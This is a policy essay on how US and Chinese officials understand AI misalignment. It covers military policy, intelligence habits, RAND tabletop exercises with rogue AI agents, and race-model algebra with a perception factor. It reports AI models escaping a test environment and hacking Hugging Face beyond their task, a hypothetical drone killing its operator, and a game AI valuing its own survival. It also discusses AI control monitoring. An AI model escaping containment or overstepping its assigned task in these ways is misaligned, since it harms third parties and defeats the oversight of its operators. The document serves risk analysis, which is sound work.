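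The directive is meant to reduce failures that lead a weapon to attack something it shouldn't. The causes it lists include human error, software bugs, jamming, enemy hacking and unanticipated battlefield situations. A misaligned system might fit under the last of these, but the directive mainly treats failure as a system falling short of its design. More frequent testing will reveal ordinary faults, but it may miss misalignment in a model that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

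At least one American officer has described misalignment accurately. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, described a thought experiment at a conference in London. A drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade it to strike, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton presented this as a real simulation, but later said that he had misspoken and that nobody had run one. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but it does show that the idea of misalignment had reached the part of the Air Force that tests AI.

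Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has come closer than any other senior American official to saying that the military accepts the risk. In an AI strategy memo of January 2026, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Taken literally, this is the choice the racers make in the 2013 model. But in the same memo he objected to models with "ideological" tuning and to suppliers' limits on lawful military use, so by "alignment" he may have meant a chatbot's politics or its refusals. His one sentence on alignment isn't enough to tell whether he did.

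When Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of Claude, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He seems to see an AI's refusal to follow an order as a sign that its supplier has inserted itself into the Pentagon's chain of command. That concern is reasonable, since a private company's executives don't answer to voters. But if a model disobeyed for some other reason, he would probably still blame the company.

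The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must follow the technologies that could produce AGI, examine how rivals are pursuing it, and write a policy for adopting and overseeing such systems and limiting their risks. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The members are senior enough to change policy, but the law would allow them to spend nearly all their time on how to get AGI before China does. The report will be useful evidence if it discusses what to do about a system that resists its operators.

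Chinese military writers also worry about systems they can't rely on. Defence scholars in Chinese journals have complained about opaque algorithms, poor data and models that an enemy could easily fool. In July 2025 writers in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. They wanted designers to make such robots obey, respect and protect people. China's government told other countries in a 2021 position paper that weapons must stay under human control.

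The Party has another reason to insist on this. Mao Zedong's rule was that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party, and the PLA is still formally the Party's army rather than the state's. A weapon that chose its own targets would break that rule, just as a disloyal general would.

This tradition could make Chinese commanders more careful with AI or less careful. Xi Jinping has removed many of his most senior generals since 2023, and a leader who distrusts his officers may prefer an AI system that takes orders directly from him. The system would have no factional ties or family business interests, but it could still have learned the wrong goal.

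### Why the agencies look for a person

Intelligence analysts usually judge a threat by asking what an opponent can do and what the opponent wants to do. The American political scientist J. David Singer wrote this as a formula in 1958:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

The formula multiplies capability by intent, so zero intent gives zero threat, however great the capability. Britain's nuclear weapons could do terrible damage to the United States, but American analysts don't consider them a threat. A misaligned model would also score zero, because its developers mean no harm and the model doesn't belong to an enemy. McCallum's remark that AI may never "mean" harm amounts to a warning that the formula doesn't work in this case.

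The agencies' powers also lead them to focus on human adversaries, especially foreign ones, rather than on misalignment. The CIA recruits foreign agents and the NSA intercepts foreign communications, but the law sharply restricts what either may do to Americans at home. Much of the best evidence about misalignment is in the test records of a few companies in California, and an agency can send a spy into a Chinese lab more easily than it can demand records from an American one. Its remedies are also meant for people. It can expose or arrest a hacker but has no comparable way to deal with a badly trained model.

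Analysts are usually right to look for a person behind an AI-assisted attack, because most such attacks so far have had one. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and had found several in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan. An investigator who assumed that the AI had acted alone would have missed them. In the rarer case where nobody sent the agent, searching for a culprit uses up time while the agent keeps running.

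The habit affects policy advice too. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assesses seven Chinese developers in detail. Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, accepts that any capable AI without adequate safeguards carries some risks, but thinks the most significant ones come from "the political system that builds, shapes, and deploys these systems". He also argues that Western researchers have concentrated too much on American models. He has a point about testing, since the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026. Some of his findings matter for safety in general, such as the claim that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

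But a country's political system explains misuse of AI much better than it explains misalignment. A democracy's laws may stop its government from using AI to censor people, but they do nothing to ensure that training gives a model the right goal. An American company made the models that broke into Hugging Face and took over the German wiki. Chen names two American models as dangers to China, and Remler treats Chinese models as dangers to the United States. If each government mainly examines the other's models, neither will closely examine the ones most likely to escape inside its own borders.

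### Could spies and nuclear officers adapt quickly?

These institutions are arguably better prepared than their public warnings suggest. Counterintelligence officers spend their careers guarding against trusted colleagues who secretly work for someone else. They give employees access only to the files they need, record which files each employee opens, and require two people for the most sensitive tasks. These measures don't depend on knowing a traitor's motive, so they would work in much the same way on an AI agent that has passed its tests but is secretly doing something other than its assigned task.

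Nuclear engineers also plan for failures that involve no traitor. American designers work to a standard called "always/never", under which a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. Coded locks keep a bomb from working without authorisation, and a missile launch takes more than one officer. These safeguards have to prevent an unauthorised launch or detonation whether the cause is a fire, a broken switch or a madman. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both governments already refuse to trust a machine with at least one decision.

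Some AI researchers have adopted the same approach in a field called AI control. They assume that a model may be trying to sabotage its work and look for ways to use it safely anyway, such as having an older, weaker model check its code. A counterintelligence officer would readily understand this idea, so an agency might protect itself quite well against a misaligned system even while believing that the real danger was a foreign hacker.

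The most serious limit to this comparison, though, is that AI models can be copied. If two officers who don't know each other each have a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance that both are traitors is one in 10,000, which is why requiring two people works. But two copies of the same model have the same training and probably the same flaw. If the model has a 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that both copies are misaligned is still about 1%. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that their flaws differ.

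Another difference from nuclear weapons is that an AI agent may look for ways around its restrictions, as the ministry in Beijing told its citizens in August. An agent is also useful only if it can read files and run programs, whereas a bomb can deter an enemy while locked in a bunker. Each restriction makes the agent safer but less useful, so a commander in a hurry will be tempted to remove some.

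These practices also don't reach the places where the most advanced models are trained. A spy agency can lock down its own network, but it doesn't run OpenAI's or Alibaba's data centres. Even the Pentagon doesn't yet treat new software with the caution it applies to new staff. In his January memo, Hegseth wanted the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, whereas a new analyst can wait several months for a top-secret clearance.

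## How do officials react when an AI system escapes control?

Spies and soldiers are used to finding a person behind an attack. Since 2020, researchers have run simulated crises to see how people act in an AI race or when an AI system attacks on its own. In July 2026, governments had to respond to real attacks of this second kind. In both the simulations and the real attacks, officials could understand what had happened once somebody told them. They then relied mostly on cybersecurity tools and seldom asked whether companies should stop building similar systems.

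### The Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It began in 2018 as free-form role-play and was given firmer rules a year later. Over about four years from September 2020, its facilitators ran 43 games with players who included researchers, students, company staff and some government officials. Each team plays the United States, China or a developer such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. The teams choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and they divide limited resources between safety and their other aims.

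Teams in the game that fell behind tended to neglect safety to catch up, as weak teams in the 2013 race model do when they know their own capability. But the game also shares the model's main assumption, that every team knows unsafe AI can end in disaster, because players learn this from the rules. The game is therefore better evidence of how competition affects people who know about the danger than of whether real officials know about it.

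The facilitators also noticed that players portrayed China as at least as diligent on safety as the United States. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take risks with alignment. The observation is weak evidence against him, since few of the players are likely to have had experience of Chinese government. But it suggests that people who must think through China's interests, even briefly, don't necessarily conclude that China would be reckless.

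### RAND's rogue agents

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. They were run by RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They had two hours and no preparation, and they had to work out for themselves what was attacking them.

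In the first half, somebody has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The intelligence agencies can't tell who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later. The players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

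Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former principals (the most senior decision-makers), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run was the only one in which everyone had government experience.

In every run, the players first tried to work out who was responsible, particularly whether China was involved. They also considered terrorists and a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues don't count how many players suspected each one, but they found that the preferred response depended heavily on who was responsible.

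| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

The players recognised that these responses were incompatible. A president who sent the navy towards Taiwan in the first week would struggle to get Beijing's help a week later. An intelligence service that wrongly blames a foreign state could therefore do more damage than one that admits it doesn't know. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

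Once the players knew that the attackers were AI agents, they took the problem seriously. They wanted to work with China and asked for an emergency channel that the two governments would set up in advance. They also wanted an analysis of the AI's psychology, to learn its goals and how to talk to it. This request was sensible, but it also applied the usual question about an enemy's intentions to a machine. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

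Officials doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous robots and vehicles, or that it knew which infrastructure to disconnect first. Most people who could analyse a rogue model worked for AI companies, and much of the evidence would be on private networks. The officials had no plan to follow, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far.

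The list of capabilities and plans that came out of the exercises includes shutdown switches for robots, backups for banks and hospitals, and rules of engagement for fighting an AI, but nothing about stopping companies from training similar models. RAND doesn't present the list as complete, and players in the middle of an attack had more urgent concerns than future models. Still, the players fully recognised the danger, and some of them wanted more AI as a result. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to keep AI research going during an attack because they expected to need AI for defence.

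Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, suggests that the response also depends on what players expect the winner of the race to gain. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, over six runs, players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

European officials had similar difficulties in exercises where criminals were behind the crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, presented senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France with a scenario in which criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They couldn't assess the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer told them. Their own government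 had also funded the developer, and acting against it would have meant admitting a failure of oversight. A government could face all of these problems with a misaligned model too.

### The AI 2027 exercises and the limits of role-play

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, whose scenario *AI 2027* Vance said he had read, also run exercises. They write that more than a dozen of these, with hundreds of participants, informed the scenario. They have not published systematic results, but individual players have described how the game works. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls about a dozen people around a table, with roles including a US president and a chief of staff. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll gave it values that put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

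In some later games, the organisers also decided what a government believed. In one, the US government was competent and very worried about AI, so it led an international pause and the humans won easily. In another, China's government was the competent and worried one, and everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality. The AIs won easily, partly because China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't want to stop. Two games are limited evidence, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which government recognises the danger.

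All of these exercises probably overestimate how quickly officials would suspect an AI. RAND's players knew they were in a "Day After AGI" exercise, so a rogue AI was an obvious suspect. RAND chose many of them because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. RAND also deliberately emphasised loss of control in its scenario, and its donors include Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded research on AI risk, although RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Girven, who helps to run the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Repeating a game gives a better picture of how this kind of player behaves, but it doesn't make the players typical of a government.

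The exercises are more convincing as evidence of what governments lack. A player has little reason to make up a gap such as a missing shutdown plan, and someone who knows the government from the inside is well placed to notice one.

### The attacks of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) reports that two models were involved. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Anthropic also disclosed that month that its internal models had hacked third parties. The Center for American Progress reports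 that both companies paused training on their new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

For several days, people outside OpenAI knew about an attack but not what had caused it, much like the players in the first half of RAND's scenario. OpenAI then told them the cause, as RAND's players had expected the developer to do. This was lucky, because OpenAI might have waited longer, as China's security ministry says it did over the German wiki.

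OpenAI also gave officials a label for the event by calling the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*). It expected such attacks to become more common with "the proliferation of increasingly cyber-capable models" (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). The models' hacking skill explains how they got into Hugging Face, but not why they attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, which is the alignment question.

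OpenAI had asked the models to hack something, and they went too far in pursuing it. An official could reasonably call the incident misalignment, a cybersecurity failure, or carelessness by a company that hadn't secured its test environment. All three descriptions are accurate, but each suggests a different remedy. Better defences at Hugging Face would help against the next attack of this kind, and fines might make OpenAI more careful. Only calling it misalignment gives anyone a reason to examine how the models learned to behave this way.

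### What American officials did

The first federal response was cautious. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment. These responses are weak evidence of indifference, because the FBI often declines to comment and two days is little time to work out what a novel attack means.

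Other politicians reacted more strongly. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes renewed calls for regulation and for different ways to test advanced models. By September some members of Congress were demanding hearings, and state attorneys general had opened investigations into OpenAI. Attorneys general enforce the law against companies, so they are likely to treat the attack as possible negligence. But they can also demand documents that OpenAI hasn't published, which could reveal useful facts about the models.

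The Center for American Progress notes that it was still unclear in September whether the federal government was investigating OpenAI. The government had been willing to take Anthropic's models off the market when it feared what hackers might do with them.

Federal officials' public plans for talks with China were mostly about misuse and hacking. In late August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's agenda for the talks reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a term that usually means terrorists and criminals. But no terrorist or criminal had used the models that attacked Hugging Face. Washington also suggested that American and Chinese labs should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. That could cover an attack by an AI acting on its own, but it barely addresses the training that produced the attack.

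On 14 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Trump called the danger a hoax. The federal government acknowledged misalignment most clearly two weeks later, in its accord with the AI companies. The July attacks probably influenced the accord's clause about hacking "in unintended ways", which closely matches what happened. The attacks therefore seem to have changed what the administration asked of companies, but it didn't make any of those requests compulsory.

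### What Chinese officials did

The Chinese government spoke more openly about misalignment than the U.S. government did. The state security ministry's August notice and version 3.0 of the safety framework each contained more information about the problem than anything the White House published that summer.

Chinese state media also used the companies' conduct to argue against Washington. Around the start of September, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions for talks on AI. The first was that both sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States show that any rules would bind its own companies, by investigating firms such as Anthropic and subjecting them to outside audits. The demand for audits was reasonable, and Illinois had already passed a law requiring them from 2028. But the post mainly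 attacked American companies and their government's good faith, and it made no demands of Chinese labs.

Beijing could easily be frank because the misbehaving models were American. Washington's position was closer to that of the European players who had to deal with a company their own government had backed. The Center for American Progress suspects that China's leaders worry more about an American lab rushing out a new model than about any Chinese lab, which they believe they can control. The July attacks would have strengthened that view. Beijing may therefore have learned from them that misalignment is real, but not that Chinese models could be misaligned too.

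### Do incidents change official beliefs?

Many people who worry about AI hope that a serious but survivable accident will persuade governments where arguments have failed. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like. She thinks the United States could influence China by showing honestly what happened and how it is responding. Yarhi-Milo's finding about vivid impressions supports the idea that an event can persuade governments more effectively than a report.

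Disasters have changed laws before. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The following year, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. But everyone already agreed on what an oil spill was. The accident made an old problem urgent, and nobody had to be persuaded that a new kind of problem existed.

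The opposing claim is that governments will fit an AI incident into categories they already use. A good precedent is the Morris worm of November 1988, a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had not meant it to spread so fast. The government prosecuted him for computer crime and funded a lasting team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies. Both reactions were sensible, but officials were treating the worm as a matter of crime and network security. They didn't have to consider software that might have aims of its own, because nobody needed to in 1988.

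Officials' responses in the weeks after July 2026 mostly support this second claim. Bessent talked about non-state actors, the attorneys general investigated a company, and the Chinese ministry described misalignment accurately, then advised citizens not to type identity card numbers into chatbots. They could all have understood the attack and still responded this way, because each did what their office normally does, and many offices deal with some aspect of a cyberattack.

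The incidents did affect people who were already paying attention, so the first claim isn't wrong. The employees' letter on pacing appeared within about a week of OpenAI's announcement. The SAFE AI draft in Congress covers internal models like those behind the July attacks. Its sponsors may have had the idea earlier, but the attacks made the case for it much easier to explain. Most of the people who responded this way already had some idea of what misalignment was. Incidents seem much more likely to make such people act than to change the minds of those who discount the danger.

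How officials react probably depends as much on whether a plan is ready as on the incident itself. Months before the attacks, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended tighter security for models and stronger safety cultures at the companies that build them. A minister looking for something to announce after an accident is more likely to adopt a proposal like this than to work out a new one.

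Small incidents can even make people less careful. The business school professors Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments published in 2008 that people who learned of a near miss often took more risk afterwards, because they treated it as a success. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training, strengthened their safeguards and largely restarted. An official who already trusted the companies could see this as proof that the system works. Someone more worried would point out that the companies strengthened the safeguards only after the models broke into another company.

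Other kinds of incidents would be harder for governments to misread. If a model secretly sabotaged its own developer's safety research, officials would have no hacker to pursue or outside victim to protect, so they would have to ask what the model was trying to do. In China, an attack on a Chinese company by an Alibaba or DeepSeek model would be more revealing, because the ministry could not blame American developers or tell citizens to avoid foreign AI.

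## What happens to safety when a racer underestimates the danger?

Officials who treat a misaligned AI as a hacking problem probably see less danger than the worried lab leaders do. If the lab leaders are right, those officials are underestimating it. The 2013 race model doesn't allow for this mistake, because every team in it knows the exact chance that its system will cause a disaster. But adding one number to the model is enough to show what effect the mistake would have.

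The perception factor, k, is the share of the true disaster probability that a racer perceives. In the original model, a winner with safety level s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A racer with a perception factor of k thinks the probability is only k(1 − s), so at k = 0.8 a racer perceives a real risk of 50% as 40%. A state that discounts the risk has a k below 1, and a state that doesn't recognise the risk has a k near 0. Armstrong and colleagues did not include this factor. The results below come from a new extension of their model, which uses their method of checking whether a team would gain from a very small cut in its precautions.

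### When every racer underestimates the risk

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability and that all n teams share the same k. One team considers shaving a sliver, ε, off its precautions. As before, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Winning instead of losing now seems to be worth e × (1 − k(1 − s)), because the team thinks the winner's system will work with probability 1 − k(1 − s). In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it thinks it is adding a risk of only kε. It stops cutting when the perceived gain and the perceived loss are equal:

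e(1 − k(1 − s))/μ = k/n, which gives s = 1 − 1/k + μ/(en).

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the teams choose 0 or 1, respectively. At k = 1, the formula reduces to the original result. The table shows the results for two teams at full enmity (n = 2, e = 1).

| Perception factor k | True risk, μ = 1 | Risk the teams perceive, μ = 1 | True risk, μ = 2 | Risk the teams perceive, μ = 2 |
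|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 55% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| 2/3 | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Even a modest underestimate of the danger greatly increases the risk of disaster. At μ = 1, teams that underestimate the danger by a fifth (k = 0.8) raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. Teams that underestimate it by a third drop all precautions and make disaster certain, while believing they have a one-in-three chance of success. At μ = 2, teams that judge the danger accurately would run no risk, but teams with k = 0.8 create a 25% risk.

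Underestimating the risk lowers safety a lot because it makes cutting safety seem both less dangerous and more rewarding. Suppose two teams at μ = 1 are each at a safety level of 0.5, where teams that judged the risk accurately would stop cutting. If k is 0.8, the perceived loss from a further cut of 0.01 is 0.004 instead of 0.005, because the cut seems to add less danger than it does. The perceived gain is 0.006 instead of 0.005, because the winner's system seems more likely to work, which makes winning look more valuable. The teams therefore keep cutting until safety reaches 0.25, where the perceived gain and loss are both 0.004.

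A state that underestimates the danger misjudges the risk it is taking, and it also accepts more risk by its own estimate than an accurate state would. At μ = 1, accurate teams stop at a risk of 50%, while teams that underestimate the risk (k = 0.8) continue until they perceive it as 60%.

Underestimating the danger is sometimes harmless. It lowers the formula's result by 1/k − 1, or 0.25 at k = 0.8, whatever the enmity or the number of teams. But teams still take full precautions if the result is at least 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.4, for example, the result falls from 1.25 to exactly 1 at k = 0.8, so safety doesn't change. Lower enmity therefore protects against false beliefs as well as deliberate risk-taking.

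An official who thinks the risk is 20% when it is really 25% has a k of 0.8. Lab leaders and researchers differ among themselves by much more than that. If Amodei's 25% were correct, someone who shared the typical surveyed researcher's estimate of 5% would have a k of only 0.2.

### When only one racer underestimates it

The United States and China might not misjudge the risk equally. Suppose that one of two teams has k = 0.8 and the other sees the risk accurately, with μ = 1, full enmity and each team aware of the other's view. Solving the two teams' conditions together gives a safety level of about 0.38 for the team that underestimates the risk and 0.46 for the accurate one. The accurate team would choose 0.5 against an equally accurate rival, but it chooses a lower level here because its rival is more reckless. The chance of disaster is about 59%.

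The risk falls from 75% to 59% when one of two sceptical racers corrects its view, and to 50% when the other does too. Persuading one team therefore achieves more than half of the reduction that persuading both would. But the remaining sceptic wins more often than its rival, about 58% of the time, because it gives up more safety for speed.

When all capabilities are public, the result depends on which racer is mistaken. The leader in the original model keeps its precautions just low enough that the laggard has no incentive to overtake. To overtake, the laggard must accept a safety level lower than the leader's by D, the size of the lead. A laggard that underestimates the danger thinks this sacrifice is smaller than it is, so the leader must cut its own precautions further to keep the laggard from trying. The leader's safety level becomes the larger of

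D and 1 − 1/k + D/e,

capped at 1. It never has to fall below D, because at that level even a laggard with no precautions at all can't get ahead.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3. If both racers see the risk accurately, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The laggard could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it gains nothing by doing so, because overtaking and letting the leader win (half of 0.6) are both worth 0.3 to it. Now let the laggard's k be 0.8. To the laggard, overtaking at a safety level of 0.3 seems to be worth 0.44 and letting the leader win only 0.34. The leader still sees the risk accurately, but it has to cut its safety to 0.35 before the laggard has no reason to overtake, and its chance of causing a disaster rises to 65%.

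Underestimating the danger makes the laggard behave like a more hostile one. A laggard with accurate beliefs would need enmity of about 0.86, instead of 0.5, to push the leader down to 0.35. At full enmity the mistake makes no difference, because even an accurate laggard would give up every precaution to win. Misperception therefore does the most harm between rivals who are wary of each other but would still rather lose than see a disaster.

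If only the leader underestimates the risk, the level of safety doesn't change. In this model, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow development, so the leader still wants as much safety as its lead allows. Taken literally, the model implies that if American labs are ahead, scepticism in Beijing matters more than scepticism in Washington. But real precautions also take money, staff and computing power, which a sceptical leader would be tempted to use for something else.

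### What the algebra takes for granted

The extension assumes a true level of risk that a racer can underestimate. Nobody can measure that level for advanced AI, so nobody can calculate k for a real government. The percentages in the examples depend on chosen values of μ and e, which have no agreed real-world equivalents, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

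Both racers also have the same enmity. A real state could be both more hostile and more sceptical than its rival, and an observer who saw it cutting corners couldn't tell which trait was responsible. Each racer also makes one decision and never revises it, whereas real governments can change their minds after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, or slow down when they see a rival doing so.

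In the examples with unequal beliefs, each racer knows what the other thinks. If the leader with a lead of 0.3 instead wrongly assumes that the laggard sees the danger, it keeps its safety at 0.6. The laggard, with its k of 0.8, then overtakes it with a safety level just below 0.3. The chance of disaster is about 70%, slightly higher than if the leader had known the laggard's view and cut its own precautions.

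*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that officials and scientists in one government can understand the same uncertainty differently, so a country doesn't have a single k either. For each precaution, what matters is the k of whoever decides on it. In China, for instance, the experts who wrote the safety framework may have a k close to 1, but the leaders who decide whether to make it compulsory may not.

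The extension probably exaggerates the recklessness of a state that has never considered misalignment. In the extension, such a state would have a k near 0 and take no precautions. But real governments also want AI that hackers can't steal and soldiers can rely on, and some measures they take for those reasons also reduce the risk from misalignment.

However, the original model counts only the winner's precautions, which leaves out a source of danger. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before anyone had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum and both states contribute equally to the danger, each takes half the precautions it would if only the winner's counted. Each state then bears the full loss of speed from its own caution,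 while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

### If the labs overestimate the danger

The lab leaders could instead be overestimating the danger. If a government gives misalignment less weight than they do and is right, its k is 1 and theirs is above 1. It then loses nothing by ignoring their estimates, and following their advice would slow it down.

Exaggerated fear would make the race safer as long as both sides shared it. With two teams at μ = 1 and full enmity, a k of 1.25 raises each team's safety from 0.5 to 0.7 and cuts the true chance of disaster from 50% to 30%. Competition makes teams that judge the danger accurately take more risk than is good for them, and overestimating the danger partly offsets this. But the 2013 model doesn't include time, so it leaves out the harm from delay, such as medicines that arrive late because everyone was too cautious.

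*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, suggests how long the delay might be. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation. If the labs instead follow a common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%.

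If there were no danger, those 51 extra months would only reduce the value of the prize, by about 12% at the discount rate Gan assumes, 0.25% a month. If the only two possibilities are that Gan's figures are right and that there is no danger, slowing down together is worthwhile when the chance that the figures are right is more than about one in six. If the discount rate were 1% a month, perhaps because people were dying of diseases that AI could help to cure, the chance would have to be more than one in two. A state that slowed down alone would also risk losing the race. A sceptical government can therefore have a reasonable case for going faster, but the case depends on how much value is lost to delay as well as on how likely disaster is.

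The first atomic bomb gave the US government a similar choice. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that he privately urged the government to delay development to allow time for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that the disaster was improbable, but they stayed worried until after the first test in 1945. Teller had overestimated the danger, and a long delay would have seemed very dangerous while Washington feared a German bomb. Alignment researchers don't yet have a calculation that could largely settle the question of risk, as the physicists did.

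### What published models say about mistaken beliefs

Most published models of technology races leave out mistakes about the danger, even when their subject is uncertainty. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states are unsure about capabilities but not about the danger, though some can care more than others about a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies, as they tend to about military casualties. The less the states care on average, the more dangerous the race. A democracy also takes fewer precautions against an autocracy that cuts corners on safety than it would against another democracy, just as the accurate team did against the sceptical one above.

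At least in the 2013 model, underestimating the probability of a disaster is more dangerous than underestimating its severity. Two teams with μ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5 would each choose a safety level of 0.5 if they judged the risk accurately. If they know the true probability but think a disaster would be only 80% as bad as it is, they choose 0.4. If they know how bad it would be but perceive only 80% of the probability, they choose 0.25, because they also overestimate their systems' chance of success. An official who calls the danger remote is therefore more worrying than one who says the country could recover from it.

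A state can also misjudge how much a small lead matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this decisiveness and find that states usually take more risks when it is high. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to a single pound, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that they could build a bomb, and speed began to take priority. An official who believes excited claims that AI progress is rapid and certain might cut corners for the same reason, even with an accurate view of the danger.

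*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. The states again know the risks. When they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. A capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader will gamble even when behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. The paper also describes risk compensation, in which making a dangerous technology somewhat safer encourages states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. The extra use can cancel or outweigh the safety improvement. Underestimating the danger is worse, because it makes a state bolder without making the technology any safer.

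In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) allow racers to be wrong about safety. Their players buy computing power and divide it between performance and precautions. One player knows how much safety a given amount of computing power provides, while the other thinks safety is easier to achieve than it is. Jensen and colleagues then ask which player an outsider should help by halving that player's price for computing power.

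Numerical examples solved by Jensen and colleagues suggest that a race does not always become safer when the player more worried about safety gains an advantage. Helping that player is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other player thinks safety is trivially easy. When the disagreement is smaller, helping the more worried player often makes the race more dangerous. If the players disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one. That player cuts more corners on safety under pressure, so relieving the pressure on it does more to reduce the danger. These patterns held across many examples, but they have not been proved in general.

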